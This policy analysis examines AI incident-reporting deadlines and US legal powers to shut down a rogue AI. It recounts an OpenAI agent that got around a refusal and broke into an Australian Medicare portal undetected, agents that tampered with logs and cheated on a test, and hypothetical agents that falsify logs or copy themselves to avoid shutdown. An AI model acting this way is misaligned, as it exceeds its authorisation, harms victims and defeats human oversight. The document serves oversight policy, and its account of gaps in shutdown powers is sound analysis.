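| EU, NIS2 | Operators in listed sectors, to a national response team or authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month after that for a final report | For the most important operators, up to at least €10 million or 2% of turnover | Yes, through national laws |
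| US, CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure operators, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | Reasonably believing that a serious incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Subpoena, then court action | Depends on CISA's implementing rule |
| China, incident-reporting measures | Network operators in China, to the authorities for their sector or region | Discovering an incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws | Yes, since November 2025 |

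The definitions limit these laws more than the deadlines do. In California, a loss of control or theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act reserves that term for events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. One category requires no physical harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The act excludes such behaviour in tests designed to bring it out.

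The EU's arrangement is looser in law but more exact in practice, because the AI Act sets no number of days for reporting a serious incident and the Code of Practice does. OpenAI has signed the code. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Zhang and colleagues point out that, under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay a report.

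NIS2 deals with a different cause of delay, which arises because nobody understands an intrusion on its first day. In the early warning, the operator has to report little more than that something significant has happened and whether it suspects an attack. The assessment and explanation come later. CIRCIA has a similar aim, but operators don't have to report to CISA under it until the agency's detailed rule takes effect, and CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026.

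### The Medicare portal

The best test of these deadlines is an incident in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

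OpenAI later said that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal held aggregate statistics, and ministers described the direct consequences as minor.

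Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after it began searching its old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

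If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents, California's 24-hour limit would have expired on 13 August, New York's 72-hour limit on 15 August, and California's ordinary limit on 27 August. The EU code would have required a report by 17 August if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 14 August if it had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, which it did not. OpenAI's email came two to four weeks after these deadlines.

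But none of the deadlines applied. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the breach falls outside California's definition. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU AI Act covers models on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before then. This model was unreleased, and the victim was in Australia. If the laws had applied, the reports would have gone to offices in California, New York and Brussels.

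Reporting deadlines for victims run instead from when the victim becomes aware of the incident. If Services Australia became aware on reading the email, at 2.12 pm on 11 September, China's deadline for central government bodies would have passed that afternoon. NIS2 would have required an early warning by 2.12 pm the next day, and CIRCIA a report by 14 September. The agency alerted the Signals Directorate on 15 September, too late for all three. If it became aware only when staff confirmed the flaw that day, the alert would have met the NIS2 and CIRCIA deadlines. These laws do not cover an Australian agency either, and an incident rated low would probably not have been serious enough for any of them to require a report.

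The Prime Minister's office learned of the agent's break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling Australia. The information took another nine days to pass through the government. A strict reporting deadline for developers would have removed most of the 29 days, and better handling in Canberra could have shortened the nine. No reporting law would have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

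The nine days also show the effect of having no escalation threshold. Services Australia treated the email as a software flaw to verify and fix. A "low" rating was reasonable for a flaw in an old statistics portal, but it did not reflect that an AI system had gone around a refusal and entered a government server without its developer noticing. Nobody at the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute before an adviser in the minister's office asked about it. The adviser asked partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

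### What the inquiry found

A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it better to inform those affected even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Evidently, the portal's own defences either raised no alarm or raised one that nobody acted on.

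Kwon told the committee that OpenAI staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case and the company's own account.

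OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report. They acknowledged that it was up to them whether to notify, as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

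On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate, rapid review by its own agencies. The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (actions that the developer did not intend) and for cyber incidents caused by agents. News reports nevertheless announced mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government also promised a regulator able to impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it rapidly, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. If an OpenAI agent broke into the same kind of portal in December 2026, the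 company would therefore still decide for itself when to tell the government.

The committee's final report, published in late November, makes 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and a protection known as "limited use". *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that regulators could not base penalties on what a company had been obliged to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. This seems sensible, since a developer's logs are often the only full account of an incident, and a company that expects to be fined for what it hands over will take longer to report. However, a company could report damaging facts quickly to make them harder to use against it. How well the arrangement works will depend on whether regulators can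 get the same logs by other means.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Because deadlines run from discovery, a company that searches less will find fewer incidents to report. Searching is also expensive. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The search behind those notices covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. It uses about 7,000 specialised processors to run the AI models that read the records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

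Both companies made these searches after the Hugging Face attack had become public. A developer facing less embarrassment might not have searched, and most developers would struggle to pay for it. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to come with duties to monitor and keep records, because otherwise the most careless companies will appear to have the fewest incidents.

Many incidents also fall outside the legal definitions because they happen during tests and do little damage. Nearly every incident that became public in the summer of 2026 was of this kind. The log tampering that investigators described in July comes closest to California's category of deception. The exclusion for tests might not apply to it, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, not their honesty. But a lawyer could reasonably argue that agents trying to cheat on a test had not shown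 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The rapid review in Australia recommends a broader approach that would cover misaligned behaviour and support the reporting of near misses. An authority could then receive too many reports to read any of them properly, much as one email in a public inbox was nearly overlooked. Anthropic's review suggests that a well-chosen definition could avoid this, since only six of its roughly 141,000 test runs involved unauthorised access to real systems. A rule that required a report of any such access, whatever the harm, would have covered those six runs, the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach without requiring reports of all unusual model behaviour.

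Models with published weights are a harder problem. Somani and colleagues warn that users can modify them with little oversight. The person running the model may be careless, hostile or unaware, and in most cases is not a "frontier developer" with a duty to report. If a model had copied itself to a rented server, it might have no willing operator.

The remaining source of information is the victims. Rules such as NIS2 help because they require an operator to report a significant incident even if it doesn't know who or what caused it. But victims miss a great deal, as Services Australia and two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases did, although Hugging Face is an exception. Critical-infrastructure rules set the level of security that operators must maintain, and so also determine how much a government hears about AI systems that no developer is watching.

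Someone also has to combine the reports. In the United States, a developer's report under SB 53 goes to California's emergency office, while a victim's report under CIRCIA would go to a federal agency. If both laws had covered the July attack, each office could have received a different part of the information, just as each of the two companies did.

### Employees and outside monitors

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels for AI companies' employees and protect those who use them. California's SB 53 does some of this. It bars developers from punishing employees who assess safety risks when those employees report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Wasil and colleagues also propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, so that a worried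 employee would not have to explain the whole subject.

Such channels can pass on only what employees already know. In the Medicare case, they might have helped between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach, but they could not have helped in June. California's protection might not have covered this case, because a break-in at a statistics portal is hard to present as a catastrophic risk.

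Regular interviews could reveal things that nobody thinks are worth reporting. Wasil and colleagues propose that a government agency routinely interview staff at frontier developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May and again on 4 July. Neither would have led anyone to call a hotline, but an interviewer who asked what had gone wrong lately might have heard about both before the agents reached Hugging Face.

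The most intrusive remedy is to put outsiders inside the company. Wasil and colleagues propose auditors modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with privileged access to security information. In early advice sent on 12 October, the Australian committee also asked for independent experts within leading AI companies who would report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report calls for evaluators with "employee-like access". Developers that train their models abroad, such as OpenAI, could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

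Embedded evaluators would be more useful for checking that the automated monitoring works, and for making sure its findings reach people outside the company, than for reading logs. An evaluator would not have found the Medicare breach by reading logs, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs and needed AI models to get through them. At present governments have only OpenAI's word that its new alarms work as described. If an outside evaluator had been in place, the 29 days of silence would have required that evaluator to stay silent too.

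It is unclear who would do this work. The Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston's organisation, represents technology workers. When the government announced its plan, the society asked where the plan included the people who would do the work, and how anyone would know they were capable of it. Developers would also have to let evaluators in, and a developer outside the reach of Australian, American or European law has no reason to do so. Evaluators at the company that published a model's weights would not see what other people's copies were doing.

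## Could the United States order a shutdown today?

Suppose federal officials know which data centre is running a rogue AI, but neither the developer nor the data centre's operator will switch it off. The officials would need legal authority to order a shutdown. Congress has not passed a law for this situation, so they would have to adapt an emergency power meant for wars, sanctions, military production or power shortages, or go to court.

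Colgan and colleagues examined the bluntest order, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the obstacle as mainly legal. The grid's rules don't provide for quickly disconnecting an industrial customer, and they were written when events inside one building could hardly endanger people thousands of miles away.

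Electricity law is only part of the picture, since other statutes deal with networks and property. These are the federal emergency powers that come closest:

| Power | Trigger | Who may use it | What it can compel | How long it lasts | Fit with a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | For cable networks, "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | President | Closure or government control of network facilities | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | Could isolate a data centre, but only with a war in prospect |
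| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | President, after declaring a national emergency | A freeze or ban on using property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable | Reasonable for a foreign system, poor for an American one |
| Defense Production Act | A need "to promote the national defense" | President and agencies he delegates to | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | As long as the order stands and Congress keeps the act in force | Untested as a way to stop anything |
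| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an emergency in the electricity supply | Secretary of Energy | Generation, delivery and connection of power | 90 days at a time if it conflicts with environmental law | Poor, because it supplies power |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A "grid security emergency" that the President identifies in writing | Secretary of Energy | Measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability | 15 days, renewable | Possible if the AI threatens the grid itself |

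### Closing networks in wartime

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in federal law to an internet "kill switch". It lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". He can close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

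A data centre's traffic travels mostly by cable, which the act treats as wire communication, so the stricter trigger applies. A runaway AI could easily amount to a public peril, but that would meet only the easier trigger, which covers satellite and mobile links. These serve mainly as backups.

A threat of war ordinarily means a threat from another state, which doesn't describe an agent that breaks into hospital networks because it took its task too far. The argument for an order would be stronger if the agent had attacked a nuclear-armed state's networks and that state blamed the United States, because a threat of war would then exist regardless of its cause. Judges seldom second-guess a president about whether such a threat exists, so an order might stand long enough to be useful even if its legal reasoning was weak. However, network firms would still have to carry out the order, and their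 lawyers would recognize that weakness.

The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services "incidental to" transmission. This covers routers and exchange points but would be hard to extend to the servers that run a model. An order under section 706 would therefore at best contain the system without shutting it down.

### Sanctions and production orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis for most American sanctions, requires a threat to have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A model run by a foreign company, or stolen by a foreign state, would meet that condition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would not, because they came from an American company's own tests. The case is less clear for an American system with copies on foreign servers, but a president could argue that a substantial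 part of the threat came from abroad.

The act also requires a foreign interest in the property concerned. If a foreign firm rented servers in Virginia, the President could prohibit their use. He probably could not do so in Colgan and colleagues' example of an agent on leased servers, unless the mid-sized firm or its equipment had a foreign owner or creditor. The act's phrase "any interest" is broad, but officials would need time to find a foreign interest.

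Recent rulings suggest that courts will hold the government to the act's wording. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under the act did not include a power to impose tariffs. An order to stop using certain servers has a firmer basis, because the act expressly lets the President "prohibit" the "use" of property. The act also protects trade in "informational materials", which might limit orders against published models. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, and someone who distributes model weights could try the same argument.

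The Defense Production Act of 1950 requires neither a foreign connection nor a declared emergency. It lets the President make firms put government orders first and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, a term that Congress has extended to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could propose allocating a data centre's entire capacity to a federal agency, which would then leave the machines switched off. The wording arguably permits this, but Congress wrote the act to obtain goods and services, and a court might well decide that a shutdown does the opposite.

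One practical advantage of the act is that it protects firms from damages for anything that results from obeying an order under it. A data-centre operator who fears a lawsuit from the tenant would therefore have less reason to hesitate. But a wilful violation carries only a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and the fine would be trivial for a large cloud company.

### An emergency power for shortages

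Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act looks promising because the government uses it often and quickly. The Secretary of Energy can act without notice or a hearing. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the last two years. The 21 earlier orders all responded to short crises such as hurricanes and extreme cold.

These orders are hard to use for a shutdown because everything they can compel brings power to customers. The Secretary may require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity and the temporary connection of facilities, but not the disconnection of a customer from the grid. One could argue that an order to deliver electricity to one place allows the utility to withhold it from another. That argument works only during a shortage, when utilities already withhold power from some customers to supply others.

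Section 202(c) can be triggered by war, a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". A court ruling about a coal plant has largely ruled out using those last words for an AI emergency. In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to retire, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay available, and Michigan sued. The D.C. Circuit threw out the order on 11 September 2026. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) confines section 202(c) to a risk of "substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states.

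An agent that steals money or disrupts hospitals through the internet does not reduce the electricity supply, though one about to disable power stations might qualify as an emergency. The court accepted that an emergency can exist before the harm arrives, such as when a deteriorating nuclear plant risks a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. But it held that the "mere possibility" of a shortfall is not enough without specifics about how severe or likely it is and when and where it would occur. In the first hours of an AI incident, officials could probably show little more than a possibility. They would also have to show that the state responsible for the power supply had not acted and would not act in time.

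The department's own regulation further limits when it can act. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant Retirement* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, notes that the regulation defines an emergency under this section as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Benesch adds that judges now assess for themselves whether a real emergency exists, after a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended their deference to agencies' interpretations of the law.

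The Michigan ruling may not be final. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider it, arguing that the panel limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". If the states succeed, the department will be able to use its power in more circumstances, but it will still be a power to supply electricity.

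Washington's use of the section in October shows that its ordinary purpose is very different from a shutdown. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* describes an order in force from 13 to 16 October for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. The order directed PJM on which power plants to turn on or keep running, and let it call on backup generators as a last resort. Backup generators help the grid because their owners draw less power from it, but a data centre that effectively leaves the grid by switching to its own generators can keep its computers running.

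Federal regulators also defer to the states over cutting supply to a customer. On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, rejected a PJM proposal that would have let large users connect sooner if they agreed to have their supply reduced ahead of grid emergencies, partly because it found this would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. If even a voluntary arrangement intrudes on state authority, a federal order to disconnect an unwilling customer when there is no shortage has little chance of being upheld.

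On the same day, however, FERC allowed PJM to keep a registry of facilities that need 50 megawatts or more, including data centres, with their locations and the source of their capacity. In an AI emergency, officials could use it to find a large site and the companies that supply it. The registry would not show who rents the servers inside, and a smaller data centre could run a dangerous model without appearing on the list.

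### Does a rogue AI commit a "malicious act"?

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. Of the five powers, only this one has a trigger that mentions hostile activity over computer networks. Under the U.S. Code, a grid security emergency can arise from "a malicious act using electronic communication", an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a direct physical attack. The event may have happened or be an "imminent danger".

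It is an open question whether an AI that nobody directs can commit a malicious act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a rogue agent "does not necessarily act with malicious intent" and may pursue its assigned goal by means that exceed its authority. The July agents fit that description because they were trying to find out how a test was scored. If malice requires a wish to do harm, nobody has shown that the agents or their developer acted with malice.

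The government could answer that "malicious" describes the act and not a state of mind. Section 215A does not say who must commit the act, and breaking into a control system and disabling it is the sort of act that people call malicious without asking about the motive. The section's purpose also supports this reading. Congress wanted the grid to survive certain events, including solar storms, which involve no intent.

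The storm can also support the opposite argument, however, because Congress listed this natural cause separately. That suggests it did not expect "malicious act" to cover harm without a culprit. If every damaging use of electronic communication counted, the word "malicious" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid such readings. The Energy Department's procedural rule in the Federal Register (2018) paraphrases the phrase as "a cyber-attack using electronic communication", but this does not settle the matter, since people use "attack" both for what a person does and for what a program does.

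The broader reading seems better for an agent that breaks into grid systems and damages them, but a court might not adopt it. This uncertainty may matter less early in an incident than later. Hugging Face could not tell whether a person had directed its attacker, and an official who saw a similar intrusion at a utility would have good reason to suppose that someone had.

The rest of the trigger excludes more cases than the word "malicious" does. The act must threaten devices or networks essential to the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, and the disruption must have significant adverse effects on that reliability. The Secretary's orders must also protect or restore that reliability. An agent that emptied bank accounts or shut down a hospital's computers would not create a grid security emergency, however many people it hurt. The agent in the leased-servers example has broken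 into utilities, so the section might apply to it, but only once there was evidence that it could disrupt the power system, not just access a utility's billing records.

If the trigger is met, the Secretary may issue orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, which covers parts of the bulk power system, broadly the large power stations and high-voltage lines. A very large data centre connected directly to a transmission line might count as a user. A small one on a local distribution line probably would not, though the Secretary might still be able to order a transmission company to cut off the whole area around it. The Secretary can also designate facilities as critical to national defence, and the section then protects the lines that serve them. If a data centre had that status, the law would treat its power supply as something to keep running.

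### How fast would a grid order be?

The President must first send the Secretary a written determination that an emergency exists. Under the eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the department's emergency council then meets at least once, divides up the work and sends the Secretary its recommendations. Next, the department tries to consult industry groups, the operators concerned, other agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico, among others.

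The Secretary may skip nearly all of this when time is short, using other procedures and issuing an order without notice or a hearing. Consultation is required only as far as practicable. The rules would allow the department to act within hours if it had already worked out which substation fed the building, who else depended on it, and whether the order was lawful. Otherwise, it would have to work these out during the emergency.

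The rules also assume that an enemy does not read the department's website, where the department posts companies' requests for clarification or reconsideration of its orders. The department sends orders through the fastest available channel, preferably the electricity industry's existing coordinating bodies. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the computer systems officials use to carry out a shutdown. An order given by telephone, with an agreed way to verify it, would be safer than one that depends on email.

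Utilities may also hesitate because neither section 215A nor section 202(c) expressly mentions customers who sue for breach of contract after losing power. Section 215A excuses a company that violates the Federal Power Act while obeying an order, unless it acts with gross negligence. It also gives companies section 202(c)'s protection for breaches of environmental law. The U.S. Congress' *FAST Act* (2015), which created section 215A, preserves that protection even if a court later sets the order aside. A utility's standard terms may cover contract claims, but its lawyers would want to check them before it cut power.

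### Data centres that keep running

A lawful and rapid order to cut the power could still fail. Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons it might, including difficulty physically locating the agent, the data centre's backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. They point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Two incidents in Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, give an idea of how well backup power systems work. In July 2024 a transmission line failed there and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid. A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, found that the data centres' own protection systems had automatically moved them to backup power. A year later, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun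 County. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites the state's environmental agency as saying that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days.

Several days would be enough for an intrusion like July's, so an order to the utility alone would leave an agent plenty of time and might also warn it. To stop the computers, officials would have to block fuel deliveries or send someone inside to shut down the generators and batteries, and that person could switch off the servers instead.

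Some new data centres barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Not all of them will be built as announced, since New Mexico has rejected a gas pipeline for the largest one Axios describes, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle. But an order to a utility would have no effect on those that do open. Cutting off the main on-site supply may not be enough either. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July, it kept running on diesel generators.

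### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues consider a court order more realistic. Backup power makes no difference to this approach, because a judge can order whoever is able to switch off the servers to do so.

The Justice Department can seek an injunction under a federal fraud statute when a person is "violating or about to violate" certain laws, including those against mail and wire fraud. The judge may take any action "warranted to prevent a continuing and substantial injury". Victims who have suffered damage or loss can also sue for an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Microsoft has for years brought such cases against the operators of botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over.

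Both routes assume a human wrongdoer. Fraud requires an intention to defraud, and the hacking offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In the leased-servers example, the firm running the agent has seen only falsified logs and believes that nothing is wrong. If victims show the firm what the agent has been doing and the firm keeps it running, a judge could more easily find that the firm knows about the intrusions and has chosen to continue them. An early, well-documented warning is therefore useful even if the firm ignores it.

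The order must also bind the data centre, which may have done nothing wrong. The government could name its operator as a party or rely on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to make a telephone company help with surveillance of its customers, provided the burden was reasonable. Switching off one tenant's servers is a small burden, but a judge might refuse to close a whole building with other tenants because that burden is much larger.

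Where the harm is immediate and irreparable, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Judges can sign such orders within hours, but preparing the evidence is likely to take longer, because somebody has to connect the intrusions with a particular set of servers and explain why the damage will continue. Heatmap News notes that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court-ordered disconnection takes effect. That is a serious objection if the agent can find other hardware. If it cannot, a restraining order within a day or two would prevent most of the harm in the leased-servers example, which develops over several weeks.

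Police can also seize the machines. A federal warrant can cover property used to commit a crime, including rented servers. Such a seizure can disrupt other customers. When the FBI raided a hosting company's site in Reston, Virginia, in June 2011, it took whole racks of equipment, and several unrelated websites went offline. The company complained that the agents were interested in one client but had removed the servers of dozens.

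### Deleting software from other people's machines

Seizing a server does not remove the programs that an agent has left on its victims' computers. A 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure made it much easier for the FBI to remove them. Before the change, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only within one district. Under Rule 41(b)(6), a single judge can authorise remote access to computers anywhere in the country if someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are. A single judge can also do so in a hacking investigation if the victims' damaged computers are in five or more districts.

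The nearest working precedent for removing an AI agent's footholds is the operation against PlugX, a malicious program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to control computers and steal information. One version copied itself between machines on USB sticks. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address the hackers had once used to control it. The program had kept spreading, and infected machines were still contacting that address for instructions. Sekoia found that PlugX contained a command to delete itself, and French police organised an operation to send that command to infected machines.

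The Justice Department joined in, obtaining the first of nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the department's announcement on 14 January. The FBI tested the command beforehand to make sure it would not damage anything else, and informed the owners through their internet providers.

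Much of this would apply to an AI incident. PlugX was copying itself without its makers' supervision, the owners of the infected computers did not know it was there, and the FBI needed no emergency declaration. The main difference is that PlugX always contacted the same address and had a built-in command that would remove it. An agent could leave behind new accounts, stolen passwords and small programs that differ from one machine to the next. Each would need its own remedy, with no built-in removal command to rely on.

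The operation was also slow, taking about five months to cover a few thousand machines, even though PlugX did nothing to resist. The FBI could go faster in an emergency, but a Rule 41 warrant requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred, so the lack of a human culprit is again a problem. Investigators may be able to satisfy a judge early on, while an unknown human attacker is still the most likely explanation, but their case weakens if they learn that an AI agent acted on its own. The procedure is better suited to cleaning up after containment than to stopping a system in time.

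### Governors

States have two advantages over the federal government. They regulate electricity service to customers, and many governors can invoke emergency powers in a much wider range of situations than federal officials can. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that state laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A rogue AI could fit that description without any argument about malice, foreign sources or the electricity supply.

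Many governors can suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property after declaring an emergency. A governor might therefore be able to suspend the rules that protect a customer from disconnection, or take over the data centre and have its staff switch off the servers. Virginia's governor would matter most because the state has so many data centres. No governor has used these powers for this purpose, and a court would ask how the emergency threatened the governor's own state. If an AI agent running in Virginia were attacking hospitals in Ohio, Virginia's governor might struggle to show a danger to Virginia, and Ohio's governor could not order a shutdown in another state.

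The COVID-19 pandemic led to new limits on these powers, making them less dependable. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio also imposed limits. A time limit of weeks would still allow a shutdown in the first hours, but it could hinder threat neutralisation, because a declaration could expire while investigators were still looking for what the agent had left behind. The Cato Institute would go further and rule out commandeering property in AI emergencies, which would remove the governor's most direct way of stopping the machines.

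### Who would lead in Washington?

Authority in Washington is similarly scattered. The President must make the first decision under section 706, the sanctions law and section 215A. The Secretary of Energy gives orders about the grid, and the Justice Department goes to court. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents, PPD-41, made the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, the lead agency for pursuing attackers. It made the Department of Homeland Security the lead for helping victims and the Director of National Intelligence the lead for intelligence support. That division works for ordinary hacking, but in an AI incident the most urgent task may be to stop a company's own product, which is neither pursuing an attacker nor helping a victim.

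The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is an obvious candidate to fill this gap. It could bring the agencies together and quickly settle which power to use, but only Congress can give it statutory powers of its own. The Force would still need the President's written determination and the Secretary of Energy's order to use section 215A, and the Justice Department and a judge to get an injunction.

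The US government showed that it is willing to intervene in access to frontier models when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026. The suspension limited who could use two models whose weights Anthropic had never published, but it would not shut down an agent already running on leased servers.

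## What new US shutdown powers are proposed, and are they well designed?

Congress and California are considering powers designed for AI emergencies, so that officials would not have to adapt laws about wars, sanctions or power shortages. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. The bills in Congress lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

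The proposals differ most over who should decide on a shutdown. One bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order it, a second would leave the decision to the developer, and a third would require the government to persuade a judge first.

### An order from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) came before the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others as a hosted service or in a similar way, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

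These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. After determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take action in proportion to the incident's nature and immediacy. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers, so the company would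 have to carry out the order itself.

The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the court that threw out the Michigan coal-plant order.

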